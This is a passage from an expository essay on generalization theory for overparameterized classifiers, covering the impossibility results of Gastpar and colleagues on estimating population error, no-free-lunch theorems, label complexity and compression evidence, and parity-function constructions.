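- For a learner drawn uniformly from all deterministic interpolating learners, the estimate is within (d − n)/(4d) of the population error with probability at least 1/2. (The accuracy and the probability in this condition are exact only up to terms that vanish as d grows.)

If n is at most d/2, the class is therefore not estimable with accuracy (d − n)/(4d) and failure probability 1/2, again up to vanishing terms. This accuracy is at least 1/8.

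The learner in the second condition is another form of the guessing learner. A deterministic learner has one fixed answer for each possible training set, so drawing such a learner at random amounts to choosing, for each training set, a random labelling that fits it. The failures are therefore not confined to one peculiar algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues summarize the theorem by saying that estimation fails for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

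They illustrate this with an ordinary set of natural images, such as MNIST or CIFAR-10, in which every image is equally likely and the number of training examples is half the number of images. For 60,000 images with two possible labels, d = 60,000 and n = 30,000. Large networks can produce every labelling of such a set. Zhang and colleagues' construction does so for 60,000 distinct images of 28 × 28 pixels with one hidden layer and 120,784 weights.

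The training examples are independent draws, so some images come up more than once and others not at all. The probability that a given image never comes up is

(1 − 1/60,000)^30,000 ≈ e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607.

About 36,400 images therefore remain unseen. The guessing learner is right on all the images it has seen and wrong on about half of the others, so it makes about 18,200 mistakes, a population error of 30.3%. With so many images, the standard deviation of this error is only about 0.17 percentage points, so the error is almost always between 29% and 32%.

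The proof of Theorem 2 uses a simpler count. A sample of n draws contains at most n different images, so at least d − n images are unseen, and the guessing learner's average error is at least (d − n)/(2d), which is 25% when n is half of d. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the error falls more than d^0.6/d below its average is less than exp(−2·d^0.2). For 60,000 images, the probability of a shortfall of more than 1.2 percentage points is below two in a hundred million. Theorem 1 therefore applies with α close to 25% and β close to 1, which gives an accuracy limit of half of 25%, or 1/8.

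The average error would be exactly 25% if the 30,000 training images were all different, as they are when somebody splits a dataset in half. Independent draws can repeat images, so the average error is 30.3%, which raises the accuracy limit from 12.5 to about 15 percentage points. With ten equally likely labels (MNIST and CIFAR-10 also have ten), a guess is wrong nine times out of ten, so the guessing learner's error is about 55% and the limit is about 27 points.

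The simpler count is looser for larger samples. With 60,000 draws, d − n is zero, so the formula gives no limit. But such a sample still leaves about 37% of the images unseen, and the guessing learner errs on about 18%. The training set typically contains every image only after roughly 700,000 draws, when the learner no longer has to guess.

Gastpar and colleagues say that in this setting any estimator "would not perform better than a random guess". Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two learners to run. Because both learners produce the same pairs (S, h) equally often, seeing a pair does not reveal which one ran. The population error is still equally likely to be 0 or about 30%, and no number is within 1/8 of both. Any estimator therefore comes within 1/8 of the true error at most about half of the time. Guessing 0 or 30% at random, without using the data, does equally well.

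The error of either learner alone is easy to estimate. An estimate of 0 is always right for the informed learner, and an estimate of 30% is right to within two percentage points for nearly every run of the guessing learner. A later result by the same group agrees with this. For known algorithms, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) relates the existence of tight bounds to the conditional variance of the algorithm's error, which measures how much the error can still vary once the sample is given. Given the sample, the standard deviation of the error is less than 0.2 percentage points for the guessing learner, but about 15 points when a hidden coin toss chooses the learner.

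A few new labelled images would also remove most of the uncertainty. The informed learner labels 20 fresh draws without a mistake, while the guessing learner has less than a one in a thousand chance of doing so. Gastpar and colleagues exclude such test data from their question because a test set measures the error but does little to explain it. An estimator also cannot reserve part of S as a test set, because it has to be accurate for learners that fit every example in S.

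### The average over all labellings

The probabilities in Theorem 2 are for a labelling drawn uniformly from all 2^60,000 possible labellings, almost all of which look like coin flips. Any rule for recognizing cats that is fixed in advance will agree with fewer than one in 10^130 of these labellings on at least 55% of the images. Real labels are far from typical, since similar photographs usually share a label. The theorem therefore does not imply that estimation fails for half of the problems people work on.

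Someone who already has the correct labels of all 60,000 images can also easily build an estimator for that particular labelling, by defining E(h, S) as the fraction of images on which h disagrees with those labels. This estimator is exact for every learner when those labels are the true ones, but useless for nearly all other labellings. The definition of estimability rules it out by requiring the same E to work for every labelling.

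By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner beats guessing on unseen images on average over all labellings, and the guessing learner's poor performance on those images is an example. Theorem 1 also applies to learners that succeed, such as the informed learner. Its population error is 0 for every labelling, but nobody can establish this from its training set and output alone.

### How high a valid bound must be

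Unlike an estimator, which may be wrong in either direction, a generalization bound may be too high but only rarely too low. Suppose that a bound computed from h and S is valid with probability at least 95% for every algorithm and every realizable distribution. The guessing learner's population error on the 60,000 images is almost always above 29%, so the bound must exceed 25% in at least about 95% of the draws of a labelling, a training set and a guess. The informed learner produces the same pairs (h, S) equally often, so the bound also exceeds 25% in at least about 95% of draws for this learner, although its population error is always 0.

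This is again an average over labellings, so a bound could be lower on some of them. But at most about one in ten labellings can have the bound below 0.25 on more than half of their training sets, because otherwise the bound would be below 0.25 in more than 5% of all draws.

Gastpar and colleagues also give a shorter argument, which needs only one learner. Take a bound of the usual form, with a complexity term C(h, S), and use it to build a learning algorithm. Among all the classifiers that fit the training set, this algorithm returns the one with the smallest complexity term. Its training error is 0, so its population error is at most its complexity term whenever the bound is valid. The true classifier also fits the training set, so its complexity term is at least as large. Together these give

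population error of the returned classifier ≤ C(returned classifier, S) ≤ C(true classifier, S).

If C were usually small for the true classifier, this algorithm would usually have a small error whatever the labelling, and no algorithm does in an overparameterized setting. So for some labelling the algorithm returns a classifier with a large error, and C is then large for the true classifier too. The informed learner returns that true classifier and has a generalization gap of 0, so the bound is loose for this learner. Gastpar and colleagues use this argument to find one combination of algorithm and distribution on which a bound is loose, and they use Theorem 1 to show that there are many such combinations.

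A perverse learner gives a higher floor. It has the true labelling built in and always returns the worst case for uniform convergence, the classifier that is right on every training image and wrong on every other image. For a randomly chosen labelling, the true labels of the unseen images are coin flips, and so are their opposites. The perverse learner therefore produces the same pairs (S, h) as often as the informed and guessing learners do, but its population error is about 61%. A bound that also holds for this learner must be at least about 0.6 on nearly all of these pairs, which makes it vacuous when there are two labels. The floor of 0.25 is lower, but it does not depend on an algorithm designed to fail.

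A bound can be loose even when it uses both the labels and the learned classifier, as a margin bound does. In an example by Gastpar and colleagues, the inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere with many dimensions, and a flat boundary through the centre separates the two labels. The learner returns this boundary whenever it fits the training data, so its training error and population error are both 0. But some training points lie very close to the boundary. With 1,000 examples on a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, the closest point is typically only about 0.00004 away. A margin bound that is small only when all the training points are far from the boundary is therefore large here, even though the classifier makes no errors.

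### A given bound on a given network

Theorem 2 rules out tightness on most labellings but allows a bound to be tight on a few. It therefore does not show that any particular bound is loose for any particular trained network, as Gastpar and colleagues say. For example, a bound can be built around one classifier h₀, fixed before seeing any data. If the learner returns h₀, the bound is its training error plus Hoeffding's margin. If the learner returns anything else, the bound is 1. This bound is valid for every algorithm and every distribution. If h₀ is the true labelling of the 60,000 images and the learner returns it, then with 30,000 examples and 95% confidence the bound is about 0.7%, close to the true error of 0. On the other 2^60,000 − 1 labellings, the informed learner still has an error of 0, but the bound is 1.

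The theorem can therefore explain why loose bounds are common, but it doesn't identify which ones are loose in practice. Gastpar and colleagues offer it as a partial explanation of earlier experiments by Jiang and colleagues (2020), who compared more than a dozen published bounds and found none that was uniformly tight. Finding out whether a specific bound is tight for a specific network requires computing the bound and comparing it with the error on test images.

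One can also question whether a measure needs to be tight. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, describe the theorem as a critique that shifts attention from how well a measure predicts to how tight it is. A measure that was always 40 percentage points too high would be useless as a guarantee, but it would still rank networks correctly. Ranking also fails in the setting of Theorem 2, because the same pair (S, h) occurs with an error of 0 and with an error of about 30%, so no function of the pair can rank one case above the other. Ranking may still be possible in a narrower setting, such as networks trained by one method on real photographs, but the evidence there is mixed. Zhang and Louis found that many measures change greatly after small adjustments to training that hardly affect test error.

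Gastpar and colleagues accept that readers may consider uniform tightness unimportant, or dispute whether their definitions fit a given published bound. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterized models state an assumption that either describes the distributions on which the bound is meant to be tight or restricts the learning algorithm. The first kind of assumption would exclude most of the 2^60,000 labellings.

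## What must be assumed about images and their labels?

The example of Gastpar and colleagues uses real images, but the proof doesn't use their pixels. It requires only that the images be distinct, so that the class can give them any labels, and the calculation would be the same for 60,000 serial numbers as for 60,000 photographs. The difficulty comes from leaving the labels arbitrary. A guarantee that is close to a low true error therefore requires an assumption about how labels relate to images, or about the learner.

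### The no-free-lunch theorem

The best-known result about arbitrary labels, the no-free-lunch theorem, concerns learning rather than estimation. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, gives a version for a class whose VC dimension is at least twice the sample size. For every algorithm that returns classifiers from the class, there is a realizable distribution on which the returned classifier has population error at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

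The proof uses 2n equally likely inputs that the class shatters and labels each one by a coin flip. A training set of n examples leaves at least half of the inputs unseen, and any algorithm, like the guessing learner, is wrong on half of the unseen inputs on average. Its average error over all labellings and training sets is therefore at least 1/4, so there is at least one labelling for which its average error over training sets is at least 1/4.

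If the average error over labellings is at least 1/4, then some labelling has an average error of at least 1/4 over training sets. For that labelling, the algorithm's error cannot be below 1/8 on more than 6/7 of the training sets, because its average accuracy would then exceed 6/7 × 7/8 = 3/4 and its average error would be below 1/4.

These constants are small. In the example with 30,000 draws from 60,000 images, every learner has an error of about 30% or more on nearly all labellings.

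More data helps, but how much depends on the distribution of images. Sutherland proves that for larger samples, some realizable distribution gives an error above (d − 1)/(32n) with probability above 1/100, where d is the VC dimension and n is the sample size. For d = 60,000 and n = 600,000, this is about 0.3%. The hard distribution in the proof puts 97.5% of the probability on a single image, so a large sample still misses many of the others. If all images were equally likely, a learner that guessed the labels of unseen images would have an average error of about 0.002% after 600,000 draws.

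David Wolpert's older version of the no-free-lunch theorem covers only errors on inputs outside the training set. Averaged over all labellings, every algorithm's error on these inputs is exactly 1/2, even if the algorithm trains a good network and gives the opposite of its answers. This average assumes that all labellings are equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) illustrate how strong that assumption is in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Under it, somebody who has seen a million ones in a row should still think a one and a zero are equally likely to come next.

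Sutherland connects the theorem to David Hume's problem of induction, that past sunrises do not logically imply another one tomorrow. But the world is not uniformly random, and experience shows that some hypothesis classes work better than others. We cannot infer from the theorem how often labellings on which a given learner fails occur in practice.

### Learning and recognizing success

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learner does badly on some labelling. Gastpar and colleagues proved that any estimator is far off for some combinations of learner and labelling, and in some of these cases the learner may have made no errors.

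It can be possible to estimate a learner's error even when the learner fails. If every label is an independent fair coin flip, no learner can do better than chance, but the error is known to be 1/2. The error can also be estimated when a task is either trivial, with the same label on every image, or hopeless, with coin-flip labels. Consider a learner that always predicts the same label if all its training labels match, and guesses at random otherwise. It succeeds only on the trivial tasks, but the training labels show which kind of task it has, and therefore whether its error is 0 or 1/2.

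The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out that such a sign always exists. The estimability theorem does, when all learners and labellings are allowed. Its proof compares an informed learner, which succeeds even on coin-flip labels, with a guessing learner, whose error is usually large by the no-free-lunch theorem. The two learners' training sets and classifiers look the same, so nothing in them can show which learner has the low error.

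### How rare regular labellings are

A labelling is regular if a short rule can produce it. A rule here is a program, in a fixed programming language, that reads all 60,000 images and prints a label for each. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a labelling given the images is the length in bits of the shortest such program that prints it.

There are 2^j strings of j bits, so at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1 programs have k bits or fewer. Each program prints at most one labelling, so fewer than 2^(k+1) of the 2^60,000 labellings have a description of k bits or fewer. A plain list of the labels takes 60,000 bits. Fewer than one labelling in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than that, and fewer than one in 10^12,000 has a description of 20,000 bits or fewer, about the length of a page of code.

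The count is the same for every programming language, so it does not depend on anyone's idea of simplicity. Even a language with a built-in command for one irregular labelling can have short commands for only a tiny share of such labellings.

Goldblum and colleagues use this count to prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Any classifier that outputs probabilities also provides a code for the labels, in which a label with predicted probability p costs −log₂ p bits. Draw n labels uniformly from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

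average bits per label ≥ log₂ C − (K + 2·log₂ K + log₂(1/δ) + c) / n,

where K is the length of the classifier's own description and c is a small constant. On random labels, a classifier can thus save hardly more bits than its own description takes up. A network that reproduces 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels must itself need about 166,000 bits to describe. The networks in the random-label experiments, with more than a million weights each, had ample room for this.

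### Evidence from real labels

The count also provides a statistical test. Given a k-bit description of a dataset's labels, we can calculate how unlikely such a short description would be if the labels were drawn uniformly at random. Goldblum and colleagues applied this test to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They trained a small convolutional network whose weights could vary in only 2,000 to 5,000 directions, so a few thousand coarsely rounded numbers were enough to describe all the weights. Their description of the labels consisted of these numbers, about 2.5 kilobytes of code, and the extra bits needed to correct the network's predictions. For both datasets, this description was far shorter than a plain list of the labels, which ruled out uniformly random labels with extremely high confidence.

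Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, reported exact code lengths. In their shortest code, the sender never transmits a network, because both sides have the images and the same training program. The sender transmits a first block of labels in full, and both sides train a network on it. The sender then uses the network's predictions to encode the next block, both sides retrain on all the labels so far, and the process repeats. A label that the network predicts with 99% confidence takes only about 0.015 bits.

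| Code | MNIST labels (60,000) | CIFAR-10 labels (50,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 199,000 bits | 166,000 bits |
| Code that includes a description of the weights | 22,200 bits | 89,000 bits |
| Network retrained as labels arrive | 4,100 bits | 45,300 bits |

These lengths do not include the shared training program. If we allow 20,000 bits for it, roughly the size of Goldblum and colleagues' code, the totals are about 24,000 bits for MNIST and 65,000 for CIFAR-10. Fewer than one in 2^175,000 of the possible ten-class labellings of the MNIST images has a description that short. For CIFAR-10, the fraction is less than one in 2^100,000.

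The result also depends on the code. In the table, two codes for the same MNIST labels differ in length by a factor of more than five. Compression gives only an upper limit on complexity, because a better code might be shorter still. Goldblum and colleagues expect their own limits to be very loose, and they add that nobody can prove mathematically that all real datasets have low complexity. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022) extended the measurements to larger datasets, including ImageNet, and searched for the shortest code by running up to 250 randomly chosen training configurations for each method.

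Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, measured how many more bits it takes to encode the labels with the retraining code, which encodes them while the network is still learning, than with the final network. This difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and above 0.9 across 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100. An estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training set had much weaker correlations on CIFAR-10, 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error.

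The strong correlation is partly to be expected, because the retraining code scores each label before the network has trained on it, much like a running test on new data. Subtracting the final training loss then gives something close to a generalization gap. The measure still usefully describes the labels, because it records how many of them a network must train on before it can predict the rest.

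In *Task Discovery*, Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) kept the CIFAR-10 images fixed and varied the labels. For each labelling, they trained two networks from different random starting points on 45,000 images and measured how often the networks agreed on 5,000 others. Agreement was near 50%, or chance level, when the images were randomly given one of two labels, and around 85% when the two labels came from dividing the ten real classes into two groups. The random labellings were a fair sample of all possible ones, so labellings with high agreement must be rare.

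They are not all meaningful to people, however. Atanov and colleagues searched for other labellings and found 32 on which networks agreed about as often as on the real classes. On average, two of these labellings matched on only 51% of the images, so they were nearly unrelated. Some seemed to depend on colour. In a separate test, the researchers labelled each image by the green value of one fixed pixel. A network learned this rule with 96% accuracy, although a person looking at the images would probably see no pattern.

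The same study shows that regular labels are not enough if the training images are unrepresentative. Atanov and colleagues chose training images whose real classes were correlated with one of the discovered labellings, and test images with the correlation reversed. Accuracy on the ten classes fell to 41%, from 78% with a random split, although they changed no pixels or labels. Drawing the training examples at random prevents this, because two labellings that differ on half of the images cannot both fit thousands of random examples.

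### Candidate assumptions

If the proof of a bound relies on an assumption about labels, the bound may not hold when the assumption is false. In other cases, the bound holds for every distribution, and the assumption only describes the distributions on which it is meant to be tight. If the assumption is wrong in such a case, the bound is loose but still valid.

**Separated classes.** Suppose that any two images with different labels are at least a distance r apart. This excludes every labelling that gives different labels to two images less than r apart. If linking all such pairs divides the 60,000 images into 1,000 equal groups, every image in a group must have the same label. With two possible labels, only 2^1,000 labellings remain, and 30,000 random examples will almost certainly include a member of every group. A learner that gives each group the label of its training examples then makes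 no errors. But r must be stated in advance, because any labelling of distinct images satisfies the assumption when r is small enough that no two images are less than r apart.

A sample can refute the assumption that close images share a label, since one close pair with different labels is enough, but it can't confirm the assumption for unseen images. The assumption also depends on how distance is measured. Wilson points out that ordinary distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity for images, since two faces turned at the same angle may be far apart in pixels. A network can learn a better measure, but then the assumption is partly about the network.

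A related assumption, smoothness, is that the probability of each label changes only gradually between similar images. If every image has a definite label, this probability jumps from 0 to 1 between classes, so limiting its rate of change requires a minimum distance between images of different classes. If labels are noisy, smoothness alone is a much weaker assumption. It allows each label to be chosen by an independent coin flip, because a probability of 1/2 everywhere is perfectly smooth, so a useful version must also limit the noise. With noisy labels, a single pair of similar images with different labels doesn't refute the assumption, since either label may be noise. Refuting it takes many labels for nearly identical images, and most datasets have only one label per image.

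**A simple labelling rule.** Suppose that some program of at most k bits computes the labels from the images. This leaves at most 2^(k+1) possible labellings and requires no measure of distance. It allows the rule based on one green pixel, which a minimum separation could exclude. A short program that prints all the labels confirms the assumption for that dataset, as the compression experiments do for suitable values of k. Refuting the assumption is much harder, because no general method can prove that a long string of labels has no short description.

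VC dimension measures how varied the classifiers in a class are, not how simple each one is. Sutherland shows this by writing the two labels as +1 and −1 and multiplying every classifier in a class by the same fixed labelling. The VC dimension stays the same however irregular that labelling is, so a class of highly irregular classifiers can have the same VC dimension as the straight lines in a plane. Choosing a small class amounts to assuming that the true labelling is in it or close to it.

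**Favourable training.** Gastpar and colleagues identify another kind of assumption behind a PAC-Bayes bound that Dziugaite and Roy computed for MNIST in 2017. As Gastpar and colleagues read it, the bound is small only if training usually ends near the starting weights, at a point where small changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss. This excludes labellings that the network can fit only by moving far away or by settling on very precise weights. Researchers can check the assumption by training the network a few times, but the check does not show what about handwritten digits makes it true. The assumption also concerns the algorithm as much as the labels.

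### Is uniform tightness a reasonable goal?

Gastpar and colleagues want authors to state assumptions like these along with a bound. They say others may not care about uniform tightness, partly because anyone can check whether a bound is tight for a particular trained network.

That objection is reasonable if the bound serves only as a guarantee. A valid bound of 10% is informative even if the same formula gives 100% on another problem, and a user can see when the value is too high to be useful. But checking tightness requires test data, which already give a good estimate of the error. The case for stating assumptions is stronger if the bound is supposed to explain why a network generalizes, because it should then also indicate on which problems we can expect it to be small.

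Wilson argues that existing theory already explains generalization in deep learning. The argument relies on what Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, meaning that the learner can represent every labelling but prefers simple ones among those that fit the data. In a PAC-Bayes bound or a bound based on short descriptions, a prior distribution expresses this preference by giving some classifiers more weight than others. The bound holds even if the prior is wrong, but a prior that suits the problem badly makes it loose.

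A soft preference excludes no labelling, so no labelling can refute it. If the preference matches the labels poorly, the bound is large. In one of Wilson's examples, a degree-15 polynomial with a growing penalty on higher-order terms did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized degree-15 polynomial, on three problems and at every sample size tested. Goldblum and colleagues similarly combined a small and a large network for images, with a penalty on relying on the large one. The combination matched the better of the two networks on CIFAR-10 (93.9%) and ImageNet (81.1%). On CIFAR-100, however, it reached 72.0%, compared with 75.2% for the small network alone.

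Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should not be used to argue for building a special learner for each problem. In another of their experiments, convolutional networks designed for images did well on tabular data that they had rearranged into pixels, even though neighbouring pixels had no natural connection. They believe that real problems from very different fields tend to have simple labels, and that one kind of learner can exploit this tendency.

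This is compatible with the impossibility theorem. Gastpar and colleagues point out that for any fixed collection of priors, a PAC-Bayes bound is still loose on about half of all combinations of algorithm and distribution, and Wilson does not claim otherwise. The prior contains the assumption about labels that Gastpar and colleagues want authors to state. Wilson and Gastpar's group disagree more about how much remains to be explained. Wilson thinks a preference for simplicity, together with the simplicity of real data, is enough to explain why overparameterized models can generalize, but accepts that the source of the preference is not fully understood. Larger networks often end up with more compressible solutions than smaller ones, and Wilson calls the reason an open question.

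## Does it help to know which learning algorithm was used?

The proof of Theorem 1 relied on the estimator being unable to distinguish the informed learner from the guessing learner. An estimator that also receives a description of the learning algorithm can distinguish them and estimate both errors accurately. Gastpar and colleagues proved in their Theorem 3 that estimation can fail even when the algorithm is known, if the same algorithm, given the same training set, is right under one distribution and wrong under another.

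### Easy and hard distributions

An algorithm-dependent estimator is a function E(A, S) of the algorithm A and the training set S. E has a complete description of A, so it can run A on S, rerun it on part of S or with altered labels, and compare the results. Estimability is defined as before, except that it now concerns one algorithm, and E may be designed for that algorithm.

Theorem 3 considers a collection of T realizable distributions, of which T₀ are easy and T₁ are hard. The algorithm learns the easy ones, meaning that on one chosen at random, its population error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The collection as a whole is overparameterized at levels α and β, so no algorithm has a population error below α with probability 1 − β or more. If β is large enough, an algorithm that does well on the easy distributions must often fail on the hard ones.

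Whether E can recognize these failures depends on how different the training sets from the two families are. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions P and Q over training sets is

d(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(S) − Q(S)|,

where the sum runs over all training sets S. The distance is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if no training set can come from both. The quantity 1 − d(P, Q) is the overlap. For example, if P is split evenly between training sets X and Y, and Q evenly between Y and Z, the distance is ½ · (½ + 0 + ½) = ½, and the overlap is also ½. When a fair coin decides between P and Q, any method of guessing the result from the training set is wrong with probability at least half the overlap, which is ¼ here.

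Let γ be a lower limit on the overlap between a sample from a random easy distribution and a sample from a random hard one. The proof draws the two samples together in such a way that they are identical with probability at least γ. From identical samples the algorithm returns the same classifier (if it is randomized, we give it the same random numbers), and E returns the same estimate. The comparison breaks down if the algorithm fails on the easy distribution, which has probability at most δ, or succeeds on the hard one, which has probability at most s. In all other cases the error is below ε under one distribution and at least α under the other, so the estimate is off by at least (α − ε)/2 for one of them. The failure probabilities for the two families therefore add up to at least γ − δ − s, and the larger of them is at least

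η = (γ − δ − s)/2.

The value of s follows from the definition of an overparameterized setting. An algorithm's success rate over the whole collection is below 1 − β, and the easy distributions contribute at least (1 − δ)T₀/T to it. Subtracting that contribution from 1 − β and dividing by the hard distributions' share, T₁/T, gives s = 1 − βT/T₁ + δT₀/T₁.

In the simplest case, the families are equally large, and the algorithm always succeeds on the easy one and always fails on the hard one. Then δ = 0 and β = ½, so s = 0 and η = γ/2. If the overlap γ is 0.9 and the algorithm's error is near 0 on the easy distributions and ½ on the hard ones, every estimator is off by about ¼ or more in at least 45% of draws. If the algorithm also fails on 5% of the samples from easy distributions, both δ and s are 0.05, and η drops to 40%. If the overlap is no larger than δ + s, η is zero or negative and the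 theorem sets no limit.

Gastpar and colleagues call this a trade-off between learnability and estimability. A learner with no inductive bias, such as the guessing learner, avoids this trade-off because it performs about equally badly on nearly every labelling.

### Parity functions

A parity function selects some positions in a string of bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. Suppose the strings have three bits and there are two training examples, 101 with label 1 and 011 with label 0. Only two parity functions fit both examples: one copies the first bit, and the other outputs 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. They disagree on half of the eight possible inputs. A learner that uses the third bit only if the examples can't be fit without it will return the first function. With this same training set, its population error is 0 if the first function is the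 true one and ½ if the second is.

Theorem 5 of Gastpar and colleagues concerns learners with this kind of preference. Given n training examples, such a learner prefers a set of 2^n parity functions, for instance those that use only the first n bits, and returns one of them whenever one fits. Each example gives an equation modulo 2 in n unknowns, which represent whether the function uses each bit. If the n equations are independent, exactly one preferred function fits, whatever the labels are, and the learner returns it. It makes no errors if the true function is a preferred one, but errs on half of all inputs if the true function also uses bit n + 1. Whether the true function is drawn at random from the preferred functions or from those that also use bit n + 1, all 2^n patterns of training labels are equally likely, so the labels can't be used to tell which family it came from.

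For random inputs, the n equations are independent with probability (1 − ½)(1 − ¼)(1 − ⅛)…, which is about 0.29 for large n. When they are independent, any estimate is off by at least ¼ for one of the two families. If we choose the family by a fair coin flip, every estimator fails with probability at least 0.144. This agrees with Theorem 5, which gives 0.14 for every learner with such a preference when n is below d, and 0.32 if the learner is also deterministic and has at least six examples. The general formula for η gives only 0.025 here, so the paper treats parity functions separately.

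### Eleven labels

The result is stronger with more labels. Replace the bits by whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, where q is a prime number, and consider functions of the form

f(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_d·x_d (mod q).

Any two different functions of this form disagree on a fraction 1 − 1/q of all inputs. If we vary the entry at a position where their coefficients differ through its q possible values and keep the rest of the input fixed, the difference between the two functions takes each value from 0 to q − 1 exactly once, so they agree on one input in q.

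With q = 11, the learner's population error is either 0 or 10/11. The probability that n random equations are independent is (1 − 1/11)(1 − 1/121)…, or about 0.90, so on about 90% of samples the training set is consistent with both values. The best compromise estimate, 5/11, is off by about 0.45 in either case. Every estimator of the error is therefore off by at least that much in about 45% of draws.

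Gastpar and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that the failure probability is above 0.4, so no estimator comes within 0.45 of the true error with probability above 0.6. Their failure probability is a little lower than 45% because the general formula subtracts the samples with dependent equations twice, once from the overlap and once through δ. Even a 60% success rate is not much better than tossing a coin between the answers 0 and 10/11, which is right half of the time without any data. They chose eleven labels because q has to be prime and eleven is close to the ten labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

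### How much does this resemble training on images?

Neural networks can represent parity functions, and stochastic gradient descent can train some architectures to learn a suitable subset of them, so Gastpar and colleagues conclude that their theorem is relevant to at least some networks. The theorem limits every estimate calculated from the learning algorithm A and the training set S. They contrast it with earlier impossibility results by Nagarajan and Kolter and by Bartlett and Long, which cover only bounds based on uniform convergence, for a linear classifier trained on Gaussian data.

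Classifying images differs from learning parities in two ways, though. First, changing one selected bit always changes the parity, but changing one pixel of a handwritten 7 almost never turns it into another digit. An image's label therefore gives information about the labels of similar images, which isn't true of bit strings. Second, an image classifier usually improves gradually as the training set grows, while a parity learner improves abruptly. With n − 1 independent equations for n unknowns, two preferred functions still fit and the learner can only guess between them, but with n independent equations it can find the correct function exactly.

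The learners in Theorems 4 and 5 also need all of their examples, because their preferred set grows with the sample so that n examples are always just enough to pick out one function. This is why the samples from the two families are so hard to tell apart, and it isn't true of datasets that a network can learn from a fraction of their images.

### Other biased learners

*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar et al., NeurIPS 2025) extends these results beyond linear functions. It describes a learner's bias by a set F of classifiers. A learner is F-interpolating if it returns a member of F that fits the training data whenever one exists. If several members fit, it can return any of them, and if none fits, it can return any classifier.

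One theorem shows that every class with a sufficiently large VC dimension d contains a set F that makes estimation hard when the training set has at most √d/10 examples. For a suitable collection of distributions on which members of F make no errors, and for every F-interpolating learner, any estimator is off by at least ¼ with probability at least 1/6. This probability is over the sample and a uniformly random choice of distribution from the collection. The theorem guarantees only that such a set exists, and the set need not resemble anything that a real network tends to learn.

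A second theorem gives an example of such a set. It assumes that F contains about 2^m classifiers, where m is the number of training examples, and that any two of them agree on close to half of all inputs. Every estimator is then off by nearly ¼ or more with probability at least 0.16. Each training example rules out about half of the remaining wrong classifiers, so after m examples about one is left on average, alongside the true one. If F were much smaller, only the true classifier would usually be left, and an estimate of 0 would be accurate. If F were much larger, the learner would almost always pick a wrong classifier, and an estimate of ½ would be accurate.

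Feldman and colleagues give a simple example of the same effect. Each data point has 2^n + 1 binary features. One feature, whose position is unknown, always equals 1, and the others are independent fair coin flips. A rule selects the feature with the highest average in a sample of n points, and the task is to estimate that feature's true average. In about 37% of samples, exactly one of the random features also equals 1 on all n points. The selected feature is then equally likely to have a true average of 1 or ½. No estimator can have a mean squared error below 1/64, even though the selection rule is known.

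The same idea works for the pool of 60,000 images with two possible labels. Suppose the learner has a list of 2^30,000 random labellings of the pool and returns one that fits the training set whenever there is one. The list is part of the algorithm, so the estimator can use it too. The true labelling is a random entry on the list, and the training set consists of 30,000 different images. On average, one wrong labelling on the list also fits these images. If the learner returns a wrong labelling, it errs on about half of the unseen images, which is 25% of the pool. If it returns the true one, its error is 0. All the labellings that fit are equally likely to be true, so when three fit, the learner is right one time in three. Averaged over the number of labellings that fit, every estimator is off by about 12.5 percentage points or more in at least 26% of draws. So knowing the algorithm does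 not by itself make an accurate estimate possible in the example with half of an image set, although this learner is absurd and ignores what the images show.

### The gap between √d and d

The theorem applies only to training sets of at most √d/10 examples, which is a severe restriction. For it to cover the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, d would have to be at least (10 × 50,000)², or 2.5 × 10¹¹. For the class of all labellings of 60,000 images, it covers training sets of at most 24 examples. If the sample is many times larger than d, uniform convergence makes the training error an accurate estimate. Gastpar and colleagues leave open what happens when the sample is much larger than √d but much smaller than d. The example with half of an image pool has a sample of d/2, which is too large for either the theorem or this open range.

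Repeated images are one reason why larger samples are harder to analyse. In the example with the list, the training images were all different. If the 30,000 examples are independent draws instead, the number of different images among them averages about 23,600, with a standard deviation of about 57. Even if the list is shortened to match the average, a typical sample leaves either only the true labelling or an enormous number of wrong ones as well, because each additional different image halves the number of wrong labellings that fit. Counting the labellings that fit shows which case applies, so this learner's error becomes easy to estimate. With only √d/10 draws from d equally likely inputs, the chance of any repeat is at most 1 in 200. The most compact non-estimable construction by Feldman and colleagues also uses a set of inputs whose size grows with the square of the sample size.

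### Stable learners

Gastpar and colleagues prove that tight bounds exist for algorithms that are sufficiently *loss-stable*, meaning that removing some training examples hardly changes the error of the resulting classifier. As Feldman and colleagues describe the method, the estimator sets aside k of the n examples, runs the algorithm on the rest, and uses the resulting classifier's error on the k examples to estimate the error of the classifier trained on all n. This requires knowing which algorithm was used and being able to run it again.

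Suppose a network is trained on 60,000 images, and training on only 50,000 of them would change its population error by at most 0.5 percentage points. The other 10,000 images can be used to estimate the error of the network trained on 50,000 to within 1.4 points at 95% confidence, so the same estimate is within 1.9 points for the network trained on all 60,000. The learners in Theorems 4 and 5 are far from stable. If one of n independent equations is missing, q preferred functions fit instead of one, and the learner's error can jump from 0 to 1 − 1/q.

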